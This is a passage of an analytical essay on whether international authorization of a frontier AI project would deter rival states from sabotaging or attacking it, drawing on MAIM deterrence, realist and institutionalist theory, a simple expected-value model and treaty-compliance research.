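# Does Legal Authorization Reduce Rivals' Incentive to Threaten an AI Project?

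## Why a rival might threaten an AI project, and what authorization is meant to change

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the world's most capable AI systems in data centers that hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware. States that fall behind may come to see a leading project as a danger to themselves, and the stronger ones could respond by sabotaging the project's computers or, at the extreme, bombing them. Here, a *rival* is a state outside the project with the means to do so, and a *threat* is its stated or implied readiness to use them. Some proposals for governing AI call for *authorization*, the formal approval of a project by an international body such as a treaty organization or the UN Security Council, in the hope that rivals would then leave the project alone.

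Two schools of international relations disagree about whether legal authorization would make a rival less likely to threaten an AI project. Realists explain state behavior by power and fear, so they expect a rival to respond to what the project can do and what the rival can see of it. Institutionalists think that rules and organizations change the consequences of an attack for the attacker and how other states react. No international body has approved an AI project, so the disagreement can't yet be tested against how rivals treat approved projects.

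### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of why such threats would arise is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They ask what a state would do if it learned that an opponent was close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. In their account, the state would fear that the opponent might keep control of the system and use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger the whole world. An attack motivated by the fear of domination is a *preventive attack*, one made now to stop an opponent from becoming much stronger later.

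Both fears apply to what the three call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people in the loop and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but that a lead of months could become impossible to close if research starts to run at machine speed. Human oversight would meanwhile be thin, so the risk of losing control would also be high. Even allies of the state running the recursion would have cause for alarm.

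Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang derive from this a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals meet any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Espionage is at the bottom of the escalation ladder, covert operations that degrade training runs are higher up, and physical attacks on data centers are near the top. A rival that escalates slowly gives the other side time to notice how seriously the rival takes the matter.

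MAIM's name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after a strike, while sabotage under MAIM comes before the project has harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to the efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. The difference explains why authorization might seem like a remedy. A country that answers a nuclear strike hardly needs to justify itself, but a country that wrecks a laboratory for what it might produce does, and its case looks worse if an international body has approved the laboratory's work.

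*Superintelligence Strategy* notes that states able to threaten a project have leverage to demand inspection of it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states will not rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence supplies one. If they are right, an approval that ended rivals' threats without giving them access to the project would remove the pressure that was going to produce inspection, a drawback its supporters may overlook.

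The other idea, which closes the paper, is a slow, "multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion". The activity that would justify sabotage when one state does it alone becomes tolerable when several states supervise it. Somebody has to authorize the recursion before it goes ahead, but supervising it takes more than an initial vote.

### Would rivals act, and would it be wise?

This question matters little if rivals would not act against the project anyway. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, but notes that Russia might have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete.

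He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone gets superintelligence. His main doubt is that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a nuclear arsenal. If China does expect this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it will respond with enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

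That 25% is the chance that the whole mechanism operates, including American retreat. The first two premises are enough to estimate what a rival would do, and their product is 42%. These are one analyst's estimates about an event without precedent, and Delaney concedes that the premises interact, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Still, they describe a rival that is neither sure to act nor sure to hold back, and a change in costs or beliefs could sway only that kind of rival.

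Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, are more sceptical. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They do not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about the other side's progress would not be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for launching one. The two governments would watch each other in near paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence, in what the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, and that Chinese experts, by most reports, do not currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

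Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a state gains very little by giving in to a MAIM threat, since it loses its program whether it gives in or defies the threat and is attacked. This argument matters more for authorization than their others because authorization could add another option, in which the state keeps its program and accepts conditions on it. Whether the rival would be content with those conditions is a separate question.

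Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states toward early attacks even without a written doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and the threat is a form of self-defense. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

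Their reply on timing is fairly persuasive, because a rival would have time to respond if a recursion takes months or years, as they say most projections suggest. On feasibility, the two sides are partly considering different targets. Disabling a whole country's AI industry might well mean hitting hundreds of sites, as the RAND authors say. Stopping one project that depends on a few enormous data centers is a smaller job, and an international body would be asked to approve a single project.

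The harder problem for MAIM is whether states can observe one another's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that this will be more difficult than the proposal assumes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that mutual sabotage can hold only if each side can detect and disrupt dangerous work faster than the other can secretly finish it. It leaves open whether states should write the red lines into international agreements. If they did, the natural counterpart would be authorization, meaning permission to cross an agreed line under agreed conditions.

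Another factor is *legitimacy*, the belief among states or publics that a project has a right to proceed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that AI training now looks normal and legitimate to most people, whereas firing missiles at data centers does not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do. As long as nearly everyone accepts that a company may train what it likes, official approval gives it little that it doesn't already have. But if states come to regard a recursion as close to an act of war, approval might be the only reason they tolerate one project and target another.

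The two camps agree more about promises than about anything else. Hendrycks and Khoja think American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Mazarr, who wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI progress, admits that there is too little trust for pledges alone to solve the problem. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. Authorization differs from such promises because it comes from a third party, so whether it reassures a rival depends on what that third party knows and can do.

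### Four arrangements, and the state of diplomacy

People who speak of an internationally approved project may have very different things in mind. Four arrangements need to be kept apart:

- **Bare authorization.** The international body approves the project. Outsiders get no right to inspect it and no share in its control.
- **Authorization with declarations.** The project's owners also report what they are training, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Outsiders can compare the reports with their own intelligence but cannot go and look.
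- **Authorization with inspection.** Outsiders can check what the project is training, who controls it and how safe it is. This access is *intrusive transparency*.
- **Authorization with shared control.** Other states have a say in the project's decisions, for example a vote on whether training continues, and perhaps a claim on its results.

None of the four exists. No international body now has the power to authorize a frontier AI project, and the diplomacy of 2026 has not created one. The UN has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a panel of experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but neither issues permits. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on November 24 that the forum gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for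 AI* (2026).

Guterres had asked for more than that a day earlier, at a summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Governments could then build a system of authorization with inspection on that foundation.

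The most detailed text of the autumn is the Paris Call of November 9, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing the non-sensitive findings and sharing warnings of serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting their models down, even during training. National authorities remain responsible for safety standards. The Call gives no state the right to inspect another's project and does not require developers to ask an international body before starting one. It therefore includes something like the declarations in the second arrangement, but without authorization.

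The Call's membership is a further limit. A Canadian government statement, reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), listed six states and ten companies and left the Call open to others; the Dutch version lists nine of each. Neither list includes the United States or China, the two countries that the argument over MAIM is mostly about. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. In September, President Trump brought top executives together in Washington to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

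### A rule for the rival's choice

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates what authorization would have to change. In it, a rival can either leave a project alone or attack it. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project gravely harms it, through domination or loss of control. Let *L* be the rival's loss in that case and *b* its benefit if all goes well, for instance from new medicines or trade. An attack succeeds with probability *s* and harms the rival by *c* through retaliation, sanctions and lost allies.

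If the rival leaves the project alone, it expects (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*. If it attacks, it pays *c* whatever happens. With probability *s* the project then stops and brings the rival neither harm nor benefit; otherwise the rival faces the same gamble as before. Subtracting one expectation from the other shows that it prefers to attack when

$$s\,[\,pL-(1-p)\,b\,] > c.$$

In the base case, *p* is 0.3, *L* is 100, *b* is 10, *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 10. The bracket comes to 30 − 7 = 23, half of which is 11.5. That is slightly more than 10, so the rival attacks. The table shows the point at which the rival would stop preferring to attack if one term changed and the others stayed the same.

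| Term | Base value | Rival holds back if the term is | What might move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of grave harm | 0.3 | below about 0.27 | inspection, shared control |
| *L*, size of the loss | 100 | below 90 | shared control |
| *b*, benefit if all goes well | 10 | above about 14.3 | a share in the results |
| *s*, chance the attack works | 0.5 | below about 0.43 | hardening and dispersal |
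| *c*, cost of attacking | 10 | above 11.5 | condemnation, sanctions, retaliation |

Authorization alone mainly affects *c*. If other states see the project as legitimate because it was approved, they may punish an attack on it more severely, and in the base case raising *c* from 10 to 12 is enough to keep the rival from attacking. Approval could also lower *p*, but only if the rival believes that the body would have refused a dangerous project. A bare statement of good intentions gives the rival little reason to lower *p*, because it is as easy to make when false as when true. Declarations give the rival slightly more evidence.

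The margins are narrow because of the numbers chosen. A state that fears for its survival would set *L* far higher. If *L* were 1,000, with everything else unchanged, the left side of the rule would rise to 146.5, and no plausible amount of condemnation would outweigh it. The rival would hold back only if it put *p* below about 3%. A project's legal standing therefore matters most to rivals that expect a serious but not fatal loss.

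Inspection can raise or lower *p*. If inspectors find nothing alarming and the rival's estimate drops to 0.2, the left side falls to 6, well below the cost. If they find a secret weapons program, the left side rises. Access may also show the rival where the project is vulnerable, which raises *s*. Even with *p* at 0.2, an *s* of 0.9 brings the left side to 10.8, and the rival attacks. Shared control could lower both *p* and *L*, since a state with a vote can object before the harm occurs. A claim on the results would raise *b*.

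Some ways of discouraging an attack don't require an international body. Mazarr proposes hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise rely on resilience. Both proposals reduce *s* in the model. But they conflict with MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see hardening as a drastic escalation.

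The rule describes attacks, but threats are easier to make. A rival that would lose more than it gained by attacking can still bluff, and the bluff may work if the project's owners cannot tell how much the rival would lose. If authorization raised *c*, the rival would have less reason to carry out such a threat but might still make it. Delaney also mentions the opposite error, in which American leaders might dismiss a real warning because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

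A public threat also changes the incentives of the leader who makes it. *Audience costs* are the political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down. Unlike the condemnation that follows an attack, they discourage restraint. Suppose authorization has raised *c* to 12, enough for the rival to hold back. If its leader has publicly vowed to stop the project and would lose 1 by retreating, the net penalty for attacking falls to 11, below the 11.5 threshold, and the rival attacks. Authorization might soften this effect by giving the leader a respectable reason to retreat. Otherwise, it is more useful before the threats begin than after.

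## The realist case: states respond to capability, not to legal standing

A realist can accept the rule for the rival's choice and still deny that authorization affects that choice much, because a vote in an international body doesn't change what the project can do or which powerful states would retaliate for an attack.

### Mearsheimer's argument

The political scientist John Mearsheimer made the general realist case in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). At the time, Western governments hoped to build European security after the Cold War around institutions such as NATO and the European Community. Mearsheimer defines institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete. States write these rules themselves, and no organization can force them to obey.

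Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some military means of hurting the others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. He argues that such states will fear one another, rely on themselves and try to become stronger than their competitors. The assumption about intentions matters most for authorization. Even if a state is reliably benign, other states cannot be certain of this, and its intentions may change later.

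He accepts that states sometimes cooperate. He explains the superpowers' Cold War arms control agreements as deals that roughly matched the distribution of power and dealt with each side's worry about cheating. He also grants that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he thinks it was basically an American tool for managing power against the Soviet Union, and that Europe was stable because of the balance of power between the two blocs. In his view, the strongest states create and shape institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power, so institutions matter "only on the margins".

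Mearsheimer also thinks that states deciding whether to cooperate care less about how much they gain than about how much they gain compared with others. A rival that thinks this way might put *b*, its benefit if all goes well, at zero if the project's owners gain more. In the base case, the left side of the rule would then rise from 11.5 to 15, and an approval that raises the cost of attack to 12 would no longer deter the rival.

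Mearsheimer's account of punishment leaves more room for authorization than his conclusion suggests. He says third parties punish an aggressor only if doing so serves their own interests. He would therefore expect states to retaliate for an attack on the project if they relied on it or feared the attacker, and otherwise to do nothing. But some states might want to uphold the authorizing body's decisions because they hope for similar protection themselves. That motive is self-interested too, and his theory gives no reason why it must always be weak.

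### What drives preventive attacks

RAND has applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their framework has four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes:

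- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- the effectiveness of different preventive strategies
- the costs of those strategies
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

The danger is greater if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and greater still if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first.

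The four variables correspond fairly well to the terms of the rule. The expected shift in power affects *p* and *L*, the effectiveness of an attack is *s*, and its cost is *c*. A belief that conflict is inevitable raises *p*, because a state that expects a fight anyway will expect a stronger opponent to use its strength. Legal standing is not one of the variables. Neither is international reaction, though it would fit under costs, alongside retaliation.

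Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that states are more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is a problem for authorization, because if the more likely attacker is the state that already has AGI, the project in most danger is the one about to catch up, and that state will have a lot of influence over any body that might approve the project. If that state is the United States or China, it can veto the approval in the Security Council.

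Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give their own reasons for doubting that states would start a preventive war. They find it hard to imagine either of the two leading countries going to war over activity that looks harmless. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers without experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to destroy a rival's program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

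None of these reasons is legal. The remark about harmless-looking activity comes closest, since approval might help a project look harmless, but most people already see AI training that way. Rendall and colleagues also think restraint could fail. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. The project would then lose the protection of rivals' disbelief when it most needed protection.

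### The rival that expects to be disempowered

How much a rival has to fear depends largely on its nuclear weapons. According to an article in Lawfare, the most important strategic question is whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, for instance by letting one country disable another's arsenal. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks this is unlikely. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not count on destroying a well-prepared opponent's weapons in a first strike, because nobody could test such a strike in advance and the defender could use decoys, keep systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly concludes that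 AGI is unlikely to bring easy victories in war generally, so preventive conflict over it should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share this view.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

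The rule shows how little a modest rise in the cost of attack matters to such a government. If *p* is 0.6 and the other terms keep their base values, the left side is

$$0.5\,[\,0.6\times100-0.4\times10\,]=28.$$

If authorization raises the cost of attacking from 10 to 12, the rival still attacks, because only a cost above 28 would deter it. The table shows the same calculation for other values of *p*.

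| Chance of grave harm, *p* | Left side of the rule | Choice if attacking costs 10 | Choice if attacking costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | hold back | hold back |
| 0.3 | 11.5 | attack | hold back |
| 0.4 | 17 | attack | attack |
| 0.6 | 28 | attack | attack |

With these numbers, authorization changes a rival's decision only if *p* is between about 0.27 and 0.31. Less fearful rivals would leave the project alone anyway, and more fearful ones would attack regardless. A larger penalty would widen the range. If approval doubled what a rival loses by attacking, to 20, it would deter rivals with a *p* of up to about 0.45. Realists would doubt that other states would impose a penalty that large on a major power for ignoring a vote.

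Realists could add that states can only punish an attacker they can identify. Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into denial (the attack looks likely to fail), punishment (it looks too damaging to the attacker) and positive inducements (leaving the project alone looks more attractive). Authorization would mostly work through punishment, but many attacks on an AI project could be covert, such as a cyberattack or the assassination of researchers. If authorization adds a penalty of 2 but other states would identify the attacker only one time in four, the expected penalty is only 0.5. That raises *c* to 10.5, and in the base case the rival still attacks.

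Anyone who wants to reassure a frightened rival should therefore work on its beliefs about capability. At a *p* of 0.6, the rival would hold back even without authorization if its expected loss fell below 40, as it might if its leaders became confident that their nuclear weapons would survive. Intelligence can either calm or alarm the rival. Delaney expects China to follow technical developments inside American projects closely, because American security probably isn't good enough to prevent it. He also notes that more of China's influential figures doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might underestimate the danger for years and then quickly become alarmed, and neither reaction would depend much on whether a project was authorized.

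### Why approval may tell the rival nothing

Authorization could also reassure a rival as evidence of the project's intentions, if the rival had reason to believe it. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* discusses Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states fight. One of Fearon's two main explanations is that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The owners of an AI project are in much the same position regarding their plans.

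*Cheap talk* is a message that is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true. In the standard model, published in 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a sender can convey less information the further its interests diverge from the receiver's. If they diverge far enough, the receiver learns nothing. Messages in their model take no effort to send. Approval takes diplomatic effort, but it is no more informative than an effortless message if honest and dishonest applicants must make the same effort and the approving body cannot tell them apart.

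Suppose there are two kinds of project, benign and dominance-seeking, and the rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it faces the second kind. For simplicity, let this be its *p*. Either kind of project gains 20 if the rival tolerates it and pays 2 to obtain approval. If approval brought toleration, a benign project would come out 18 ahead by applying, and so would a dominance-seeking one. Both therefore apply, and the body approves both. The rival can work this out too, so its belief after seeing an approval is

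$$\frac{0.3\times1}{0.3\times1+0.7\times1}=0.3.$$

The approval hasn't changed the rival's belief. Unless approval has made attacking worse for the rival, the left side of the rule is still 11.5, and the rival still attacks.

Making approval more expensive for everyone does not solve the problem. Both kinds of project still apply at a price of 19, and neither applies at 21. A high price could even make approval a bad sign, because a project that hopes to dominate the world may expect to gain more than a benign one and so value being left alone more. If toleration were worth 60 to the dominance-seeking project and 20 to the benign one, only the dominance-seeking project would apply at a price of 30, and the rival should treat approval as proof of danger.

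To work as a *costly signal*, approval has to burden a dominance-seeking project more than a benign one. If the burden were 5 for a benign project and 25 for a dominance-seeking one, and toleration were worth 20 to each, only the benign project would apply. The rival could then lower *p* to zero. A fee or a round of speeches won't produce that difference. Outside access might, because it would expose a hidden plan, while an honest project might lose little more than some trade secrets.

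In 1997, Fearon distinguished between signals that harm the sender when it sends them and signals that harm it only if it later breaks its word. An approval that carried penalties for misconduct would be the second kind. The penalties could deter a project that expected to remain within other states' reach, but the commitment problem would remain because a project that expected to become too powerful to punish would ignore them.

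The model assumes that the approving body knows only what the applicants tell it. Approval would mean more if the body had its own information and refused dangerous projects. The model also covers only intentions. A benign project can still lose control of what it builds, so even a perfectly honest application would not remove all of the rival's fear.

### The selection problem

Even if rivals threatened only unapproved AI projects, that might not show that approval deters threats, because the approving body may approve only projects that rivals already tolerate. Suppose states build ten large AI projects, and rivals are relaxed about six of them and alarmed by four. An international body that wants to avoid offending major powers approves only the six, and rivals then threaten three of the other four. Rivals have now threatened 75% of the unapproved projects and none of the approved ones,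 even though approval influenced nobody.

Political scientists have debated the same problem in research on treaties. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 against reading too much into this. Von Stein (2005) summarizes their argument in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. A state's decision to sign depends partly on whether it expects to comply, so high compliance may mean only that states sign treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

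Von Stein tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which members promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in about 26% of the yearly observations, compared with about 76% for non-signatories.

Much of the improvement that the promise seems to have produced came before countries made it. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signature. After allowing for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish countries in those four years from countries that had already signed. This is partly because the IMF generally encouraged members to remove restrictions first, and only then urged them to sign.

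Von Stein then modeled the decisions to sign and to restrict together, so that unmeasured factors, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, could affect both. The unmeasured factors that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions, with a correlation of −0.53. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment does little to constrain states apart from the conditions that lead them to make it.

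Von Stein had reanalyzed earlier work by Beth Simmons, who replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A treaty that constrains ought to screen, because a government that doesn't expect to comply has good reason to stay out. Governments may also change their policies before signing because they are about to commit themselves, in which case some of the early improvement is an effect of the treaty.

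Simmons and Hopkins also dispute the statistics. Simmons had estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and von Stein's model reduced this to 13. When Simmons and Hopkins removed the correction for selection from von Stein's model but changed nothing else, the estimate rose only to about 16 points. Most of the gap therefore came from other choices, chiefly how each model handled time. They add that von Stein's estimates are unreliable because one variable in the model predicts signing almost perfectly.

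They instead compared countries that signed with similar countries that did not. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 six-year periods in which a country signed. The matches had similar histories of restrictions and scores on rough measures of political will, such as membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 points less likely to impose restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points.

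This is reasonable evidence that signing had some effect of its own, but the interval is very wide, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. Currency restrictions also matter far less to states than national survival. Mearsheimer observes that institutionalists themselves expect less cooperation on security than on economic matters, so a finding about the IMF does little to refute him.

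Nonaggression pacts are closer to the subject, since the signatories promise not to attack each other. In a statistical study, *Contracting for Peace* (2010), Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme concluded that these pacts reduce conflict between the states that sign them. Some pacts have famously failed, including the one Germany signed with the Soviet Union in 1939 and broke less than two years later, but such exceptions are compatible with a general tendency.

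Selection may also work differently for these pacts. Von Stein compares the treaty problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The drug will look worse than it is if mostly sick people take it, and better if mostly healthy people do. Countries that accepted Article VIII were largely like the healthy patients, because they were already likely to comply. Nonaggression pacts may include many states at risk of conflict, since two countries with no quarrel hardly need to promise not to attack each other. A simple comparison could then understate the pacts' effect.

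Selection could bias estimates of authorization's effect in either direction. The projects that rivals threaten most would have the strongest reason to apply, which would make approval look ineffective. But a cautious authorizing body would reject many of them, which would make approval look effective. A useful test would have to compare approved and unapproved projects that rivals feared equally before the decision.

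### The rival's own vote

The treaty studies are also limited as evidence about authorization, because a country that signs Article VIII makes a promise about its own conduct. When an international body approves an AI project, the rival's conduct matters most, and the rival may have promised nothing. The closest parallel is therefore an approval that the rival itself votes for.

A rival's vote on whether to authorize the project is informative because a rival that intends to attack has reasons to oppose it. Suppose the project's owners think there is an even chance that the rival is hostile, and that a tolerant rival would vote for the project 90% of the time and a hostile one 20%. If the rival votes in favor, the chance that it is hostile falls from 50% to about 18%. If it votes against and the others approve the project anyway, the chance rises to about 89%. The project has official approval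 in both cases, but in the second its owners have more reason to worry than before they applied.

Voting in favor may also change what the rival does later. Simmons and Hopkins argue that a government that has built political support for a commitment will try to avoid the damage of contradicting itself. A rival that voted for a project and then sabotaged it would suffer that damage if other states found out, but one that voted against it could attack without contradicting itself. The opposing rival's leader might also have made public threats by then that would be embarrassing to withdraw.

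How strongly an approval suggests that a project is safe from attack therefore depends on the voting rules. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could not approve a project if any of them voted against it. But a permanent member can also let a resolution pass by abstaining, which commits it to much less than voting in favor. A treaty organization that decided by majority could approve a project over a major power's objection, and that approval would be weak evidence that the project was safe from attack.

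A hostile rival might vote yes to avert suspicion and then rely on covert sabotage. A later study of Article VIII by Warren and co-authors also found that shifts in the partisan orientation of a country's executive influence whether the country complies, so one government's vote may mean less to its successors.

A realist would ask how the project's owners won the vote. If they won it by giving the rival access to the project or a share of its results, those concessions, rather than the vote, may have reduced the threat, and the approval records the bargain. This fits Mearsheimer's account of arms control well. The vote can still help, since a public record can make a bargain harder to abandon, but it would probably achieve much less without the concessions.

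### How approval could increase the threat

Official approval could fail to discourage an attack, and it could even make one more likely if it strengthened a project that excludes the rival. An approved company might find it easier to buy chips, raise foreign money and recruit researchers, and several states might combine their own programs with the company's.

*Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the first state or coalition with decisive AGI would threaten the existence of all other states, through coercion or an accidental loss of control. A state outside the coalition has no obvious reason to fear it less just because it has many members.

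Some advocates of pooling openly want an advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage and that the United States must win. He presents American leadership as the only realistic path to rules against the spread of dangerous AI. If an international body approved a project with these aims, China would have good reason to see the approval as support for the coalition against it.

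The effect can easily outweigh the extra cost of attacking an approved project. Suppose the base case's *p* of 0.3 comes from a 50% chance that the project succeeds and a 60% chance that success harms the rival. If approval brings in enough resources to raise the chance of success to 70%, *p* rises to 0.42 and the left side of the rule rises from 11.5 to 18.1. Even if approval also raises the cost of attack from 10 to 12, the rival is more inclined to attack than before.

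Pooling can also protect a project. A coalition might spread the work over several countries, which would make a successful attack less likely, and its members might retaliate together. In the example, the rival would not attack if its chance of success fell below about a third or if the cost of attack rose above 18.1. An alliance of major powers could perhaps achieve either, but it would be relying on dispersal and retaliation, which realists recommend anyway. The period before those defenses were ready would be the most dangerous, because the rival would know that the project was about to become stronger and harder to stop.

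This danger depends on which states the project excludes. Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM as directed at *unilateral* dominance, so a rival would have less reason to attack a project that included it. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* therefore calls for a shared AI program under verifiable multilateral oversight, which would require the leading states to give up far more control than legal authorization alone would.

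## The institutionalist case: approval changes costs and coordinates responses

Keohane and Martin (1995), institutionalist critics of Mearsheimer, agree with him in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that states pursue their own interests, that nobody stands above them to enforce agreements, and that they cooperate only when they have substantial interests in common. But they argue that institutions matter "in conjunction with power realities", meaning that institutions have an effect of their own, whose size depends on states' power and interests. They also point out that governments commit money and reputation to bodies such as NATO and the European Union, which would be odd if these achieved nothing. If strong states use institutions to keep their power, as Mearsheimer can reply, then institutions must have some effect on other states.

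Realists hold that a state unsure of others' intentions has to assume the worst. Keohane and Martin reply that a state that does so gives up policies that would serve it better on average, and that with more information it may not have to. For a frightened rival, assuming the worst means setting *p* at 1 in the rule for its choice. With the other base values, the left side is then 50, and the rival attacks unless attacking costs more than that. At a *p* of 0.2, the left side is 6. Information that lowers the rival's estimate that far does more to discourage an attack than any plausible increase in the penalty.

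Keohane and Martin concede that institutions achieve nothing if there are only two states and their interests conflict perfectly. The contest between the United States and China does not meet those conditions, though it can look as if it does, because both governments want to avoid a world war and keep control of their own AI systems, and dozens of other states can trade with them or shun them. The presence of other states also weakens Mearsheimer's point about relative gains. Duncan Snidal, whom Keohane and Martin cite, showed that concern about relative gains is unlikely to do much harm to cooperation among more than two states, or where the gains from cooperation are large.

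Most research on international approval concerns bodies that approve a use of force, whereas authorization of an AI project would approve a potential target of force. The two are connected because a body that had approved a project would find it awkward to approve an attack on it, so a rival would lose much of its chance of getting an attack endorsed. Still, evidence about how states treat approved wars bears only indirectly on how they would treat an authorized AI project.

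### Cover for a leader who wants to hold back

A leader who thinks it unwise to attack a foreign AI project may still lose political support by holding back. Opponents at home can accuse the leader of standing by while another country builds the means to dominate everyone. If an international body has approved the project, the leader can reply that many governments reviewed and accepted it, which is easier to defend than admitting that the country was afraid to act.

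This domestic penalty is an audience cost only in a loose sense. In the strict sense, which goes back to a 1994 article by James Fearon, audience costs follow from a leader's own threat, whereas a leader who has said nothing can still be penalized for looking weak. A leader may also incur strict audience costs on purpose to make a threat more believable, but few leaders would choose to look weak. Approval could ease both kinds of pressure.

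The best evidence that leaders value such cover comes from the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and in November the Security Council authorized member states to drive it out. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), traces how the United States obtained this authorization and why other governments wanted it. President François Mitterrand of France thought the right of self-defense in the UN Charter was a sufficient legal basis for war, but he told US Secretary of State James Baker that he needed a resolution because "Fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers." Egypt and Turkey also urged Baker to go to the Council, to protect themselves against opposition at home.

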